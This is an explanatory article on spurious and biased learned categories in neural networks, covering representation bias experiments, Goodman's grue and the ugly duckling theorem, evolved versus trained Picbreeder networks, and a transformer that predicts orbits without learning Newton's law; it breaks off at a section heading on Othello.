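# Representation bias and spurious categories in learned models of the world

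## What learned categories are and how they can go wrong

A learned category is a group of inputs that a machine learning model treats alike because of its training, whether or not people have a word for the group. Engineers supply examples and a task, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text, and the categories form as the model improves at the task, seldom written in by hand. Many match distinctions that people draw, but others reflect an accident of the data, a quirk of the training method or a human prejudice. A faulty category can produce right answers for a long time, until conditions change. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists many names under which researchers have studied the problem, including shortcuts, dataset biases and simplicity bias.

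### Inside a network

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) introduces its vocabulary with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The cleaner's camera sends each picture to the control program as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot. The program is a neural network made of layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a small adjustment such as turning negative sums into zero. The numbers from the last layer drive the motors. Before training, the weights are random and the cleaner bumps into things. The training program compares the network's output with the output the designers want, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The designers choose the task and the examples,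 but not what the units in the middle layers come to respond to.

An input's representation is the pattern of activity it produces inside the network. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a table leg is in the way or how dark the floor is. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, define a feature as the result of applying some function to the input, so features can be very simple or very complicated. If table legs, shoes and sleeping cats all produce much the same activity, and the cleaner steers round them in the same way, they belong to one learned category, roughly "things to go round", even though nobody programmed that category.

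In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or displeased. According to Li and colleagues, the unit ranked with the best sentiment detectors of the time. Later researchers questioned how much the network's predictions depended on that unit, which is separate from whether the unit carries the information.

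To look for a feature, researchers use a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained to read the feature from the internal activity. With the vacuum cleaner, they would record the activity at thousands of moments, note where the robot really was each time, and fit a formula that estimates the position from a weighted sum of the units' activity. If the formula also gives the right position at new moments, the activity contains the position in an easily readable form. The network may not use it, however, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, gives this caution about probing in general. To find out, researchers have to change the activity so that the probe reads a different position, and watch whether the robot steers as if it were there. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out another limit, which is that researchers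 must choose in advance which property to look for. This is a serious problem for spurious categories, because they are often ones that nobody had in mind.

A world model is an internal model of the states of an environment and how they change. Li and colleagues leave change aside and offer a test for the states. Write w for the true state of the living room, α(w) for the camera picture of it, f₁ for the first part of the network, which turns the picture into internal activity, and g for a probe. Write φ(w) for a simplified description of the room, here the robot's place on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if, at least approximately,

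g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

If we run the network halfway on a camera picture and apply the probe, we get the robot's true place on the floor plan. Both g and φ have to be simple, because with a complicated enough probe it is unclear whether the network or the probe worked out the location. If an equally simple probe could read the floor plan straight from the camera picture, we can't call it "learned", because the network has added nothing.

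Good performance is not enough to pass this test. A program could predict every next board position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see no use in calling that table a model of the game. The distinction matters to them because people who argue about world models usually want to know whether a system will still work in conditions where it hasn't been tested.

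### Two things called representation bias

The phrase "representation bias" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, use it for a fault in the data, where the sample under-represents part of the population and the model works badly for some of the people or situations it is used on. This can happen because the designers sample the wrong population, as when they collect data in Boston for use in Indianapolis. It can also happen with a perfect sample if a group is small. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults aged 18 to 40, a medical model has few examples of them to learn from. Sometimes the sampling itself is skewed, as when hospitals hold data only on patients who seemed ill enough to need screening.

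ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, illustrates representation bias. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on them did markedly worse at recognizing a bridegroom, for example, when the picture came from India or Pakistan.

Lampinen and colleagues study how some features take up much more of a trained model's internal activity than others that matter equally to the task. They measure a feature's strength as the share of the variation in that activity that the feature's value alone predicts. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports on a small network that computed an easy feature and a hard one without error on new cases. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation and the hard one for around 5%.

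Bias in the training data is more clearly called "sampling bias", so that "representation bias" can refer to unevenness inside the model. If a robot vacuum is clumsy on carpet because it was trained almost entirely on wooden floors, the cause is sampling bias. If it detects both floor colour and staircase edges perfectly, but nearly all its internal activity varies with the colour, it shows representation bias. Either can occur without the other, though they can be connected, since a feature that is common in the training data also tends to take up more of the model's activity.

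### Why data alone do not fix the categories

Better data correct many faults, but even perfect data would not let a model find the right categories just by grouping the things that are most alike. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a theorem that shows why. He named it after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling, because it implies that a duckling and a swan are exactly as similar as two swans if every possible way of grouping things counts equally.

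The proof works by counting. Two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D, can form seven different groups with at least one member. For each pair of birds, these groups divide as follows.

| Pair | Groups with both | Groups with only the first | Groups with only the second | Groups with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swan A, swan B | AB, ABD | A, AD | B, BD | D |
| Swan A, duckling D | AD, ABD | A, AB | D, BD | B |
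| Swan B, duckling D | BD, ABD | B, AB | D, AD | A |

Every pair shares two groups, so counting shared groups gives no reason to put the swans together. The same holds for any number of objects, n. A group that contains two particular objects can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so there are 2^(n−2) such groups, whichever two objects one starts with. With ten objects, every pair shares 256 of the 1,023 possible groups. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the count in this form in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). Watanabe's own version counts the descriptions that are true of a thing, including all those built from others with "and", "or" and "not".

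Most of these groups are useless, such as the one that contains swan A and the duckling but leaves out swan B. But something has to determine which groups are useless, and the list of objects alone does not. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson examines attempts to solve this problem by counting only genuine properties. In an influential version by the philosopher David Armstrong, genuine properties can be combined with "and" but never with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that this leaves each thing with a single property, so that no two different things resemble each other at all. He instead keeps all the properties and weights them, so that sharing a colour counts for more than sharing an odd property such as being "yellow or purple".

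Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Goodman thought that a property's importance depends on the purpose at hand. At an airport, for example, a pilot cares how heavy a suitcase is and a passenger cares where it is going, so bags that are alike to one may be quite different to the other. Goodman's view is more useful for a model with a definite task, because the task determines which differences matter. But the model has to learn which ones matter from its training examples alone.

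Goodman had already shown that the same examples can support conflicting generalizations. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t has been green, and therefore also grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. For an emerald first examined after t, however, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue. *Goodman's original definition of grue*, a web page that collects his wordings, makes clear that no emerald has to change colour; in a grue world, the green ones are simply examined before the blue ones. The complaint that "grue" is an artificial combination of two colours and a date could also be made about "green" by someone brought up on "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", who would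 have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen". Goodman's answer was that people trust words with a record of successful predictions. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) later treated grue and the ugly duckling as two cases of one general theorem.

A machine learning model can learn the wrong rule when two rules fit its training data equally well. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner trains only in homes where the stairs have dark carpet. "Stop at a drop" and "stop at a dark patch" both fit the data, and the second is easier to compute. Darkness is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the right answer in training but has no stable connection with it. A rule based on such a feature is a shortcut, like that of an image classifier that identifies birds by the scenery behind them. The shortcut fails under distribution shift, when the cleaner moves to a house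 unlike those it trained in, such as one with pale stairs. Even a million more pictures of dark stairs would not fix this, but a few pictures of pale stairs and dark rugs might, because the two rules give different answers on them.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the same data. Ye and colleagues describe how some of this bias comes from the network's design. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, are built to favor local patterns that mean the same thing anywhere in the picture. Transformers, the type behind most language models, start with weaker assumptions, so they need more data. Training adds a preference for simple rules, which helps when the simple rule is the true one but does harm when it is a shortcut.

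A learner with no inductive bias could store its examples but would have no basis for predicting anything about a new one. Some bias is therefore unavoidable, and it matters which bias a model has and whether it suits the task. People get their biases from evolution, language and practical need, while networks get theirs from other sources, and researchers disagree about whether the two lead to the same concepts.

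### Kinds of faulty category

Faulty categories differ in ways that affect how to find and repair them. Another of Goodman's examples, a row of three glasses, shows two of these differences. The first glass holds water, the second holds hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and the third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. Someone who sorts the glasses by colour merges water and acid into one category, and could die from drinking the acid. They also split water into two categories, although the plain and dyed water are equally good to drink. Merging leads to the wrong treatment of at least one of the things merged. Splitting is usually wasteful, because what a learner finds out about one half does not carry over to the other.

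In a third kind of error, a proxy replaces the intended category. Suresh and Guttag define a proxy as a concrete measurement that stands for something that can't be observed directly, as a credit score stands for creditworthiness or a grade average for success as a student. In their hypothetical example, a hospital employee builds a model to detect heart attacks, finds that it misses too many in women, and improves it by adding more women's records. A colleague builds a model to rate job applicants, finds that it underrates women, and also adds more data on women, but sees no change. The first model lacked examples, but the second had learned from human ratings that were a biased proxy for ability, so more ratings from the same source only repeated the bias. Designers can introduce a proxy through the labels they choose, or a model can learn one without the designers choosing it, as the vacuum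 cleaner did with dark patches.

A category can also be too wide. Small children often call every four-legged animal a dog, and a test using only dogs would not reveal the mistake because the category includes them all. This mistake can overlap with merging, and it is both if the child already needs to tell dogs from cows. The two are still worth distinguishing because they require different tests. Comparing two known kinds will reveal a merger, but an over-wide category may be discovered only when someone tries a case nobody had thought to include.

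Uneven strength of representation is a separate fault, since it can occur even when every answer and grouping is correct. The owner of a vacuum cleaner that never falls down the stairs would notice no problem, even if its internal activity varied almost entirely with floor colour. But many standard methods of analysing networks treat the largest patterns of variation as the most important, so an engineer who relied on them could conclude that the cleaner had no category for stairs. Lampinen and colleagues concede that "bias" may be a debatable word for this, because part of the unevenness reflects real differences in how a network computes easy and hard features, but the engineer's conclusion would still be wrong.

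## Small networks that compute two features and show mainly one

A network can compute two features equally well even though most of its internal activity represents one of them. Lampinen and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training small networks on artificial data. They used artificial data so that they would know exactly which features each network had to compute.

### One easy feature and one hard one

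In the basic experiment, a network reads 32 binary inputs, each of which is 0 or 1 (the paper's appendix gives the number as 64). It has two outputs, one for each feature. The easy feature is the value of a single input, A. The hard feature depends on four other inputs, W, X, Y and Z, and equals 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

Here "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. The other inputs are random noise that the network must learn to ignore. The second feature is hard because none of its four inputs gives a clue on its own. Even someone who knows W, X and Y has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer without Z.

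The two features are statistically independent, so neither helps to predict the other. The network therefore needs both, unlike in studies of shortcuts, where the easy feature alone is enough.

The network has four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. It is trained on 4,096 examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the error. It learns the easy feature almost at once. Even before training, a linear probe can read that feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The hard feature takes much longer to learn, but by the end of training the network gives the right answer for both features on every new input.

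In the last hidden layer, just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. One might have expected them to take up similar amounts of activity, since both need the same final step from there, a weighted sum that gives a yes or a no.

Variance here means how far the activity typically lies from its average, measured as a squared distance. To find out how much of it a feature explains, the researchers fit a linear regression that predicts the activity of every unit from the feature's value alone. This is a probe in reverse. Write φ(I) for the activity that input I produces, with the average activity subtracted, f(I) for the value of the feature, and B for the best-fitting regression. The share of variance explained is

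R² = 1 − E‖B f(I) − φ(I)‖² / E‖φ(I)‖²,

where E stands for the average over inputs. The top of the fraction is the variation that remains after the prediction, and the bottom is the total. The researchers fit the regression on one set of inputs and calculate R² on another.

A feature can explain little of a layer's variance and still be perfectly readable. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is +3 when the easy feature is 1 and −3 when it is 0, and the second is +1 or −1 depending on the hard feature. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so the easy feature explains 90% of it and the hard feature 10%, but a probe could read either one without error.

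Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network uses the activity they had measured. For each feature, they took the difference between the typical activity with the feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of that difference to the network's activity or subtracted them from it. Moving the activity along the easy feature's direction flipped all the easy answers and did not change the hard ones. Moving it along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answers without changing the easy ones, except when the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard answers also took a much smaller change, as expected for a feature that accounts for less of the variance.

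The imbalance extends to single units. Most of the 64 units in the last hidden layer respond to the easy feature, and even those that carry information about the hard feature tend to vary more with the easy one. The variance due to the easy feature keeps growing long after the network has fully learned that feature, and it grows fastest while performance on the hard feature is improving most.

### Where the imbalance comes from

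One cause is the order of learning. Networks usually learn simple features first, and theorists have proved this for some simplified networks. By the time the hard feature begins to emerge, the easy one already dominates the activity. To separate order from difficulty, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature alone until the networks had learned it well, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature soon accounted for more of the activity than the hard one.

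Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways. The simplest example is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. One method computes "at least one" and "not both", then checks that both hold. Another computes "only X" and "only Y", then checks whether either holds.

| X | Y | XOR | At least one | Not both | Only X | Only Y |
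|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first method produces identical activity for the two middle rows, so it loses the information about which input was 1. The second produces identical activity for the top and bottom rows, so it loses the information about whether both inputs were 0 or both were 1. Since each method loses information that the other keeps, no formula can turn one pattern of activity into the other.

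The example also shows why a nonlinear feature gets a low score. If all four rows are equally common, the two intermediate units have a total variance of 3/8 under either method. The value of XOR explains only 1/8, a third of the total, even though the layer does nothing except compute XOR. In a layer that only copied an easy feature, that feature would explain 100% of the variance.

To allow for the different ways a network might compute the hard feature, the researchers ran the regression again, replacing the feature's value with a separate marker for each combination of its inputs. Four binary inputs have sixteen combinations, and anything computed from those inputs alone can be written as a weighted sum of the sixteen markers. A large gap between the features remained when the network had learned them together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and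 in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead. Learning order and the variety of possible methods therefore account for most of the imbalance, though neither does so alone.

How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, the network learned two easy features and two hard ones. One of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The network computed all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a common feature in effect receives more updates during training, so the network learns it earlier. Part of the difference also follows from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature present in 10% of examples has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one present in half of them, so it would explain less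 even if it shifted the network's activity by the same amount.

The researchers also trained transformers to read a string of letters and report eight of its features one after another, shuffling the order of the answers across 128 datasets. In the part of the model that produces the answers, features reported earlier generally took up more variance. Order had little effect in the part that reads the string. With English-like sentences, the number of possible answers also mattered. The identity of a noun took up much more variance than whether it was singular or plural.

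### When the pattern weakens or reverses

Networks do not always represent the easiest feature most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to name an object's colour, texture and shape. Colour is the easiest, since it can be identified from a single dot of the object. As expected, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. Residual networks, in which extra connections add a layer's input to its output, represented shape most strongly, although they too learned colour first and shape last.

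The researchers suggest that the extra connections might favour features spread over a large area, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Adding such connections to the networks that read binary inputs did not remove the preference for the easy feature. When the researchers placed two irrelevant objects in each picture and asked only yes-or-no questions, the residual networks switched to favouring colour and texture.

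Another reversal involves dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not depend too much on any of them. With plain gradient descent, the easy feature kept its advantage with or without dropout. With Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, moderate dropout gave the hard feature a slight advantage. This happened only at the very end of training, well after the network had learned to compute the hard feature on new inputs. Transformers trained on letter sequences showed no such reversal. Developers rarely train large models until they stop changing, so the researchers expect the biases of large models to resemble those seen earlier in training, but they tested only small models.

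These exceptions make the imbalance hard to correct. An engineer can't assume that the weaker signals are the more complicated ones and scale them up, because the direction of the bias can depend on the architecture, the training method and the number of objects in a picture.

### What researchers miss

Principal component analysis is the clearest case of a method that treats the largest variation as the most important. Its first component is the direction in which the activity varies most, its second is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often plot the first two components and look for clusters. For the network with one easy and one hard feature, this plot shows two neat clusters that depend entirely on the easy feature. The hard feature appears only in the third component. Each extra easy feature the network has to compute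 moves the hard feature back by one component, so with four easy features it appears in the sixth.

When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of one network's activity, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. They had to keep at least four components for it to beat chance. Sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that breaks activity down into a dictionary of features, may also miss features with small signals, because they are trained to reconstruct the activity and large signals contribute most to that.

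Similarity analysis compares whole networks, or a network and a brain, by measuring how different each system's activity is for each pair of inputs. Two systems count as similar if the same pairs are close together in both and the same pairs are far apart. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues used this method on networks whose tasks they knew. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

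This creates a problem for neuroscientists, who often use one person's brain activity to predict another's and treat that accuracy as the best any model could achieve. If two brains compute the same complicated feature in incompatible ways, neither will predict that part of the other's activity well. A model could then reach the supposed limit without computing the feature. Lampinen and colleagues argue that the standard comparisons could not rule out the same imbalance in brains as in their networks, though they do not show that brains have it.

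Changing a network's activity and watching the effect on its behaviour is a stronger test, but researchers have to decide what to change, and they usually choose something that a variance-based method has already found. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of another. Ignoring variance would not help either, since most directions in a layer are noise. In the two-feature network, only two directions in the last hidden layer can affect the answers.

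Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of what the system does, then looking for behaviour that the known features don't explain. This works well for a network with two outputs. If changing the easy feature never affects the hard answers, something else in the network must produce them. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's behaviours to check against.

Even when a network has learned both features, the imbalance can bias systems built on top of it toward the easy one. In the 2024 study, the researchers trained new classifiers on the activity of finished networks to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one.

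### Whether "bias" is the right word

"Bias" is a debatable word where the unevenness reflects real differences in computation, especially since the hard feature's weaker signal affects, for example, how small a change can flip the answer. The word better fits the effects of prevalence and training order, since two features with the same formula and use can differ in strength only because one was more common or came earlier in training.

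In their follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how little a system's activity can resemble the computation it carries out. In this method, a computer works on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step produces an encrypted result, and anyone with the key can decrypt it to get the result that the ordinary calculation would have given at that step. A probe without the key would find nothing recognizable, even though the computation is systematic. No one suggests that trained networks encrypt their activity, and the method is too slow for many practical uses. But it shows that a system can compute with a feature without representing it in a readable form, so failing to find a feature does not show that it is absent.

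### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network may also represent the right features in a disorderly way. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means the network handles a single concept with several disconnected mechanisms. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. These faults closely resemble splitting and merging, but they concern the network's internal mechanisms and can occur even if all its answers are right. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each concept has one mechanism and separate concepts don't affect each other.

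The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more favourites. The program then produced a new generation by randomly altering and recombining the small networks behind them. Visitors had no set target and could choose whatever looked interesting. Each network draws one picture by taking the position of a dot and returning its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The activity of each hidden unit, plotted over all positions, is also a picture, so one can see the whole computation.

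One of the pictures visitors discovered was a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote its network in standard layers without changing the computation. They then used gradient descent to train a network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks' hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two sides of the skull match only in the final output.

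To find out what each connection does, the researchers changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, another makes it wink, and the picture still looks like a skull after most changes. In the trained network, changing a weight smears or distorts the picture and nearly always breaks its symmetry. Similarly, an evolved network that draws an apple has a weight that swings the stem from side to side, but in the trained copy, the weights that change the apple's size also change the stem.

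Kumar and colleagues trace the difference to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything like a face, and later generations built on it. Gradient descent trained the network directly on the finished picture, and the network learned the two halves separately. As in the two-feature experiments, what a network learns first seems to affect how it represents what it learns later. The fixed target may matter more than gradient descent. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used the evolutionary program to reproduce particular Picbreeder images without human guidance, and the resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals.

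The paper compares only three pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and relies on judging them by eye. The authors chose which weight changes to print, although they published the complete set and say they tried to show both kinds of network at their best. The comparison also favours the evolved networks because visitors to Picbreeder kept the pictures whose variations they liked, and so spent generations selecting networks that change in appealing ways. Gradient descent was given only a single finished image, which did not show that the skull's mouth could open.

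A more technical objection is that the trained network might be well organized in a way that single units don't reveal, because a feature can be spread over many units in fixed proportions. Kumar and colleagues replotted the network's activity using principal components and found only slightly more order, but the directions with the most variance need not be the meaningful ones. In a better check, which doesn't depend on how one describes the activity, they changed many weights at once in random directions. Again the evolved picture varied sensibly while the trained one lost its structure. The disorder also appeared in networks with a more conventional type of unit.

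The paper's claims about large models are more speculative. In one of its examples, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, each in three trials out of three. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. One would expect the error if GPT-3 had separate mechanisms for counting stationery and animals, but a single mechanism that is sensitive to wording could also produce it. As the skull example shows, answers alone are not enough to determine which mechanism produced them.

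### Later tests

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the first attempt to replace judgement by eye with a score, and its results suggest that the shape of the network matters a great deal. The researchers alter each weight slightly and ask a model that can interpret images whether the result still shows, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. Networks trained by gradient descent scored best at one depth for each picture, and much worse with more layers or fewer. When the researchers kept the evolved network's wiring and retrained its other weights, they also got partly symmetrical hidden patterns.

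This kind of wiring is not normally known in advance, so Do and colleagues tried to find it by pruning. They repeatedly found pairs of units in the same layer with nearly the same activity, removed one of each pair, and retrained the rest. In one case this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero on all three pictures. The new method always scored above zero, though in its weakest version only 5% to 7% of the weights passed. The score is a rough measure because weights that have no effect on the picture pass, as do weights that cleanly open the mouth.

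Two of the original authors, Lehman and Stanley, have since shown that gradient descent can do better without any breeding. In their 2025 paper with Kumar they had suggested that an open-ended search might be necessary. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead train a second network alongside the first. It is an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. In one version, it takes the pattern of each hidden unit over the whole picture and compresses it to just two numbers. Regular patterns survive this better than irregular ones. The main network then learns to minimize

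task error + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets how much regularity counts. The researchers rescale each pattern first, so that the network can't reduce the error just by making its activity smaller. They also train the autoencoder only on the parts that it already reconstructs best, because otherwise it would adapt to the irregular patterns it is meant to discourage.

With this addition, a network trained to draw the butterfly produced almost the same picture with much more regular hidden patterns. This was unsurprising because the training rewarded regularity directly, so the researchers also tested whether it helps with a different task. They trained a transformer on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. An ordinary transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new problems reliably. With the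 autoencoder, the typical run needed about a twelfth as many steps, not counting those used to train the autoencoder itself. This is better evidence that regular representations are useful, although both tasks are small and have a very regular structure. Kumar and colleagues had warned that compression is not enough, because the most compact description of a skull might have no separate control for the mouth.

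Ordinary training can produce orderly representations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies transformers trained to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by several independent parts. A model could track every combination of the parts' states or track each part separately. For two parts with three states each, that means nine combinations or two sets of three states. The transformers learned to track each part separately, even when they had more than enough room for all the combinations.

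This result and the skull are compatible if the deciding factor is whether the training data show the parts varying independently. The sequences showed this, but a single picture of a skull never shows the jaw moving or one eye closing. Thomas (2025) makes a related theoretical argument in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that many internal arrangements fit the observations equally well, so little in training favours a tidy one. To help determine how far the problem extends, Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two different skulls, then four, then eight and more, and checking whether it eventually represents their symmetry once for all of them or just accumulates more fragments.

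## A transformer that predicts planetary orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry could not solve. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law, and found that the network the team trained had not. Keyon Vafa, the lead author, said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the team was asking only whether such models had made the leap from Kepler to Newton so far, not whether they could. A second team later traced part of the failure to how the first had fed positions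 into the network.

### Accurate orbits and meaningless forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. They recorded each system as a sequence of positions at intervals of a week or six months. Language models read and predict tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. To turn the positions into tokens, the researchers divided each coordinate's range, which is 100 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion of these tokens.

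The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. A planet moves little in a week, so even predicting that it stays where it was can score well. The transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's for predictions one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller for predictions a hundred steps ahead.

Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

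F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force, giving it the true value at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions. From five samples of solar systems, the program produced five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance altogether, and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

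The task was feasible, because symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases. The five strange formulas all describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network, so they do not mean that the transformer contained five laws of gravity. Symbolic regression must return some formula, and it will return an arbitrary one if the predictions follow no simple rule.

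A variant with only two bodies of similar mass in each system also failed, with a force proportional to m₁/eʳ. The researchers gave a smaller test to three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so their failure was in recognizing where it applied.

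### The inductive bias probe

A model might do badly at predicting force for reasons specific to that quantity. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It trains the model on many small new tasks and examines how the model generalizes from a few examples of each, whereas the probes in earlier sections read a model's internal activity. A model that has learned the true states of the world should give the same answer for inputs that lead to the same state, but may give different answers for inputs that lead to different states.

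The simplest setting is a corridor with five positions. An agent starts at position 1, and each token moves it one step left (L), one step right (R) or leaves it where it is (here written P, for pause). It can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5. A transformer first learns to predict the next token in long random walks. RRL and RP both end at position 2, so a model of the corridor should treat them alike and distinguish them from RR, which ends at position 3.

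In the test, the researchers randomly label each position 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on a small set of sequences, each with the label of its final position, and then use it to label other sequences. They do this 100 times, each time with a fresh copy and new random labels. Two sequences that end in the same position should get the same label every time. Because the labels are random, sequences that end in different positions should get matching labels only about half the time.

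Suppose position 2 has the labels 0, 1, 1, 0 over four rounds, and position 3 has 0, 0, 1, 1. Three imaginary learners might answer as follows.

| Learner | RRL (position 2) | RP (position 2) | RR (position 3) | RRL and RP agree | RRL and RR agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the position | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Merges positions 2 and 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
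| Splits position 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The first measure, R-IB, is the inductive bias towards respecting state. It is high when sequences that end in the same state get the same answer. The second, D-IB, is the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, and it is high when sequences that end in different states do not keep getting the same answer. Write m_D(x) for the answer that the model gives to input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) for the true state. Before rescaling,

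R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The learner that tracks the position would then score 1 on both. The one that merges would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and the one that splits would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Both measures are necessary because a model that gives every input the same answer would still score 1 for respecting states.

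In the real corridor experiment, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, although its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

Orbits don't have a finite number of possible states, so this version of the test compares degrees of similarity. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of a planet's mass, position and velocity. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

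### Othello boards that allow the same moves

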